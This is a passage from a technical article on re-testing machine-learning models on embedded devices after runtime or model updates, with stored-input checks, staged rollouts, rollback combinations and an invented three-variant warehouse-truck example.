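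The choice of inputs matters more than their number. One of Rane's 8-bit conversions changed about 2.4% of labels overall but about 25% among near-ties. If an update had the same effect, the chance that 20 randomly chosen images would all keep their labels would be 0.976²⁰, or about 62%. For 20 near-ties, it would be about 0.3%. The set should also include scores close to each alarm threshold, examples of rare but dangerous classes, and inputs that produce very large values inside the network.

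Comparing raw scores is even more sensitive. If the approved version always gives the same output for a given input, a hash of that output is enough. If it can give several, the device needs either a list of the known outputs or a tolerance based on the error budget.

The check needs little storage or time. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours takes up about 150 KB at 8 bits per value, so 20 images take up 3 MB. At 20 milliseconds each, they run in 0.4 seconds. A set of 200 would take 4 seconds, which may be too long for every start but is acceptable after an update.

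Most stored inputs should be tensors, so that a failure points to the model, runtime or processor. A few should be original image files, to test the decoder and resizing code. Neither kind tests the camera. A start-up test runs on a cool, lightly loaded device, so it may miss a fault that appears only when the processor is hot or busy.

The manufacturer has to decide in advance what the device will do after a failed test. A driving aid could switch itself off and warn the driver. A patient monitor might have to keep running with a simpler alarm rule, because losing all monitoring could be worse than relying on a slightly altered model.

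Many automated test systems let a developer regenerate the expected outputs with one command after an update. The new version then passes because the test compares it with itself. Someone should compare the new expected outputs with those of the reference model and the previous release before approving them.

### Staged updates, rollback and mixed fleets

In a staged update, the manufacturer sends the new version to a small group of devices first and watches for problems. A randomly chosen group can miss a rare variant. If one device in 500 has an unusual chip, a random group of 300 has only about a 45% chance of including one. The first group should therefore include every known variant, however rare.

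During this stage, some devices have enough spare capacity to run both versions on the same real inputs, while only the old version controls the product. Engineers can then compare the two versions' outputs without needing correct labels. Running both uses extra memory and power, and the new version can slow the old one, so engineers have to measure the effect on timing.

Rollback means returning to the previous version when an update causes trouble. It is safe only if it restores the whole environment that the manufacturer tested. Suppose an update changes both the model and the driver, but the device can restore only the model. The old model then runs with the new driver, a combination that perhaps nobody has tested. This is more likely because many devices, for security, block the reinstallation of an older operating system with known flaws. The manufacturer needs separate test results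 for each combination that rollback can create.

Updating the operating system, runtime and model separately also increases the number of combinations to test. With three device variants, three operating-system versions, two runtimes and two models in use, there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. If the manufacturer ships the operating system, runtime and model as one package and supports only two packages at a time, there are 3 × 2 = 6.

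Replaying stored inputs on 36 combinations is feasible, since 30,000 inputs at 30 milliseconds each take 15 minutes per combination. Physical tests are the bottleneck. Running a two-day track test on all 36 combinations would take 72 days, compared with 12 days for six. App makers usually cannot bundle the operating system with their app, so they may have to limit the app to phones they have tested.

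### A worked case: one runtime update, three variants

In an invented example, a warehouse truck stops when an 8-bit model gives "person" a score above 0.6. The truck comes in three variants: A has a four-core processor, B has a newer eight-core processor, and C adds an AI accelerator. The camera runs at 30 frames per second, and the error budget for the person score is 0.01.

The runtime's maker releases an update that fixes a security flaw and adds faster 8-bit routines. The model file, image code, drivers and operating system stay the same. The truck's manufacturer replays 30,000 independent stored inputs on each variant with the old and new runtimes.

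**Variant A** gives bit-exact outputs. Its processor lacks an instruction that the new routines need, so the runtime still uses the old ones. By the 3/n rule, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 similar inputs would give a different output.

**Variant B** uses the new routines, and its person scores move by up to 0.004, which is within the error budget. A decision can change only if the old score was within 0.004 of the 0.6 threshold, which is true of 70 test images. Of these, 11 cross the threshold, and in five of them the model no longer detects a person. The manufacturer replays the video around those five images and finds that the model detects the person one frame later. The truck travels about 7 centimetres per frame at 2 metres per second, and the engineers check this distance against the stopping distance in the safety case.

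On **Variant C**, the new runtime no longer sends one operation to the accelerator, so the CPU has to run it. The time per image rises from 24 to 41 milliseconds, over the 33-millisecond limit. The manufacturer withholds the update from this variant until the supplier corrects the fault.

The table shows what the manufacturer can keep and what it has to repeat. The last column describes a corrected runtime for variant C, which would need a newly compiled model.

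| Earlier evidence | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's test results | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Comparison of the converted file with the reference model | Stands | Stands | Stands for the original file; repeat for the newly compiled one |
| Camera and image preparation checks | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Accuracy and label tests on the device | Stands, because the outputs match | Repeat near the threshold and for rare cases, such as a person lying down | Repeat in full |
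| Timing and memory tests | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Tests of error handling, including NaN | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Stopping tests with a real truck | Stands if timing is unchanged | Stands if the replayed videos leave enough stopping distance | Repeat a sample |

The camera and image checks remain valid only because the new runtime does not process images. If it also supplied the decoder or resizing code, the manufacturer would have to repeat the checks on all three variants. Even for variant A, matching outputs do not show whether speed or memory use has changed, because a runtime can compute the same numbers more slowly.

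Withholding the update leaves the security flaw in variant C. The manufacturer has to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk that a truck reacts too slowly. Until the correction arrives, the manufacturer could disconnect these trucks from outside networks. It also has to support two runtimes and test any new model released in the meantime with both.

### What regulators and manufacturers have published

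No regulator or manufacturer appears to have published results from this kind of check on devices in service. The closest evidence from a manufacturer is Airbus Helicopters' published comparisons of the weight estimator, which include the build that failed, but the company made them during development, not after an update to a fleet. EASA asks applicants to document similar comparisons in its concept paper, but companies normally share certification evidence with the authority, not the public.

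Manufacturers may have run many such checks privately. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell how often an update changes predictions, how many faults start-up tests catch, or how often manufacturers have had to roll updates back.
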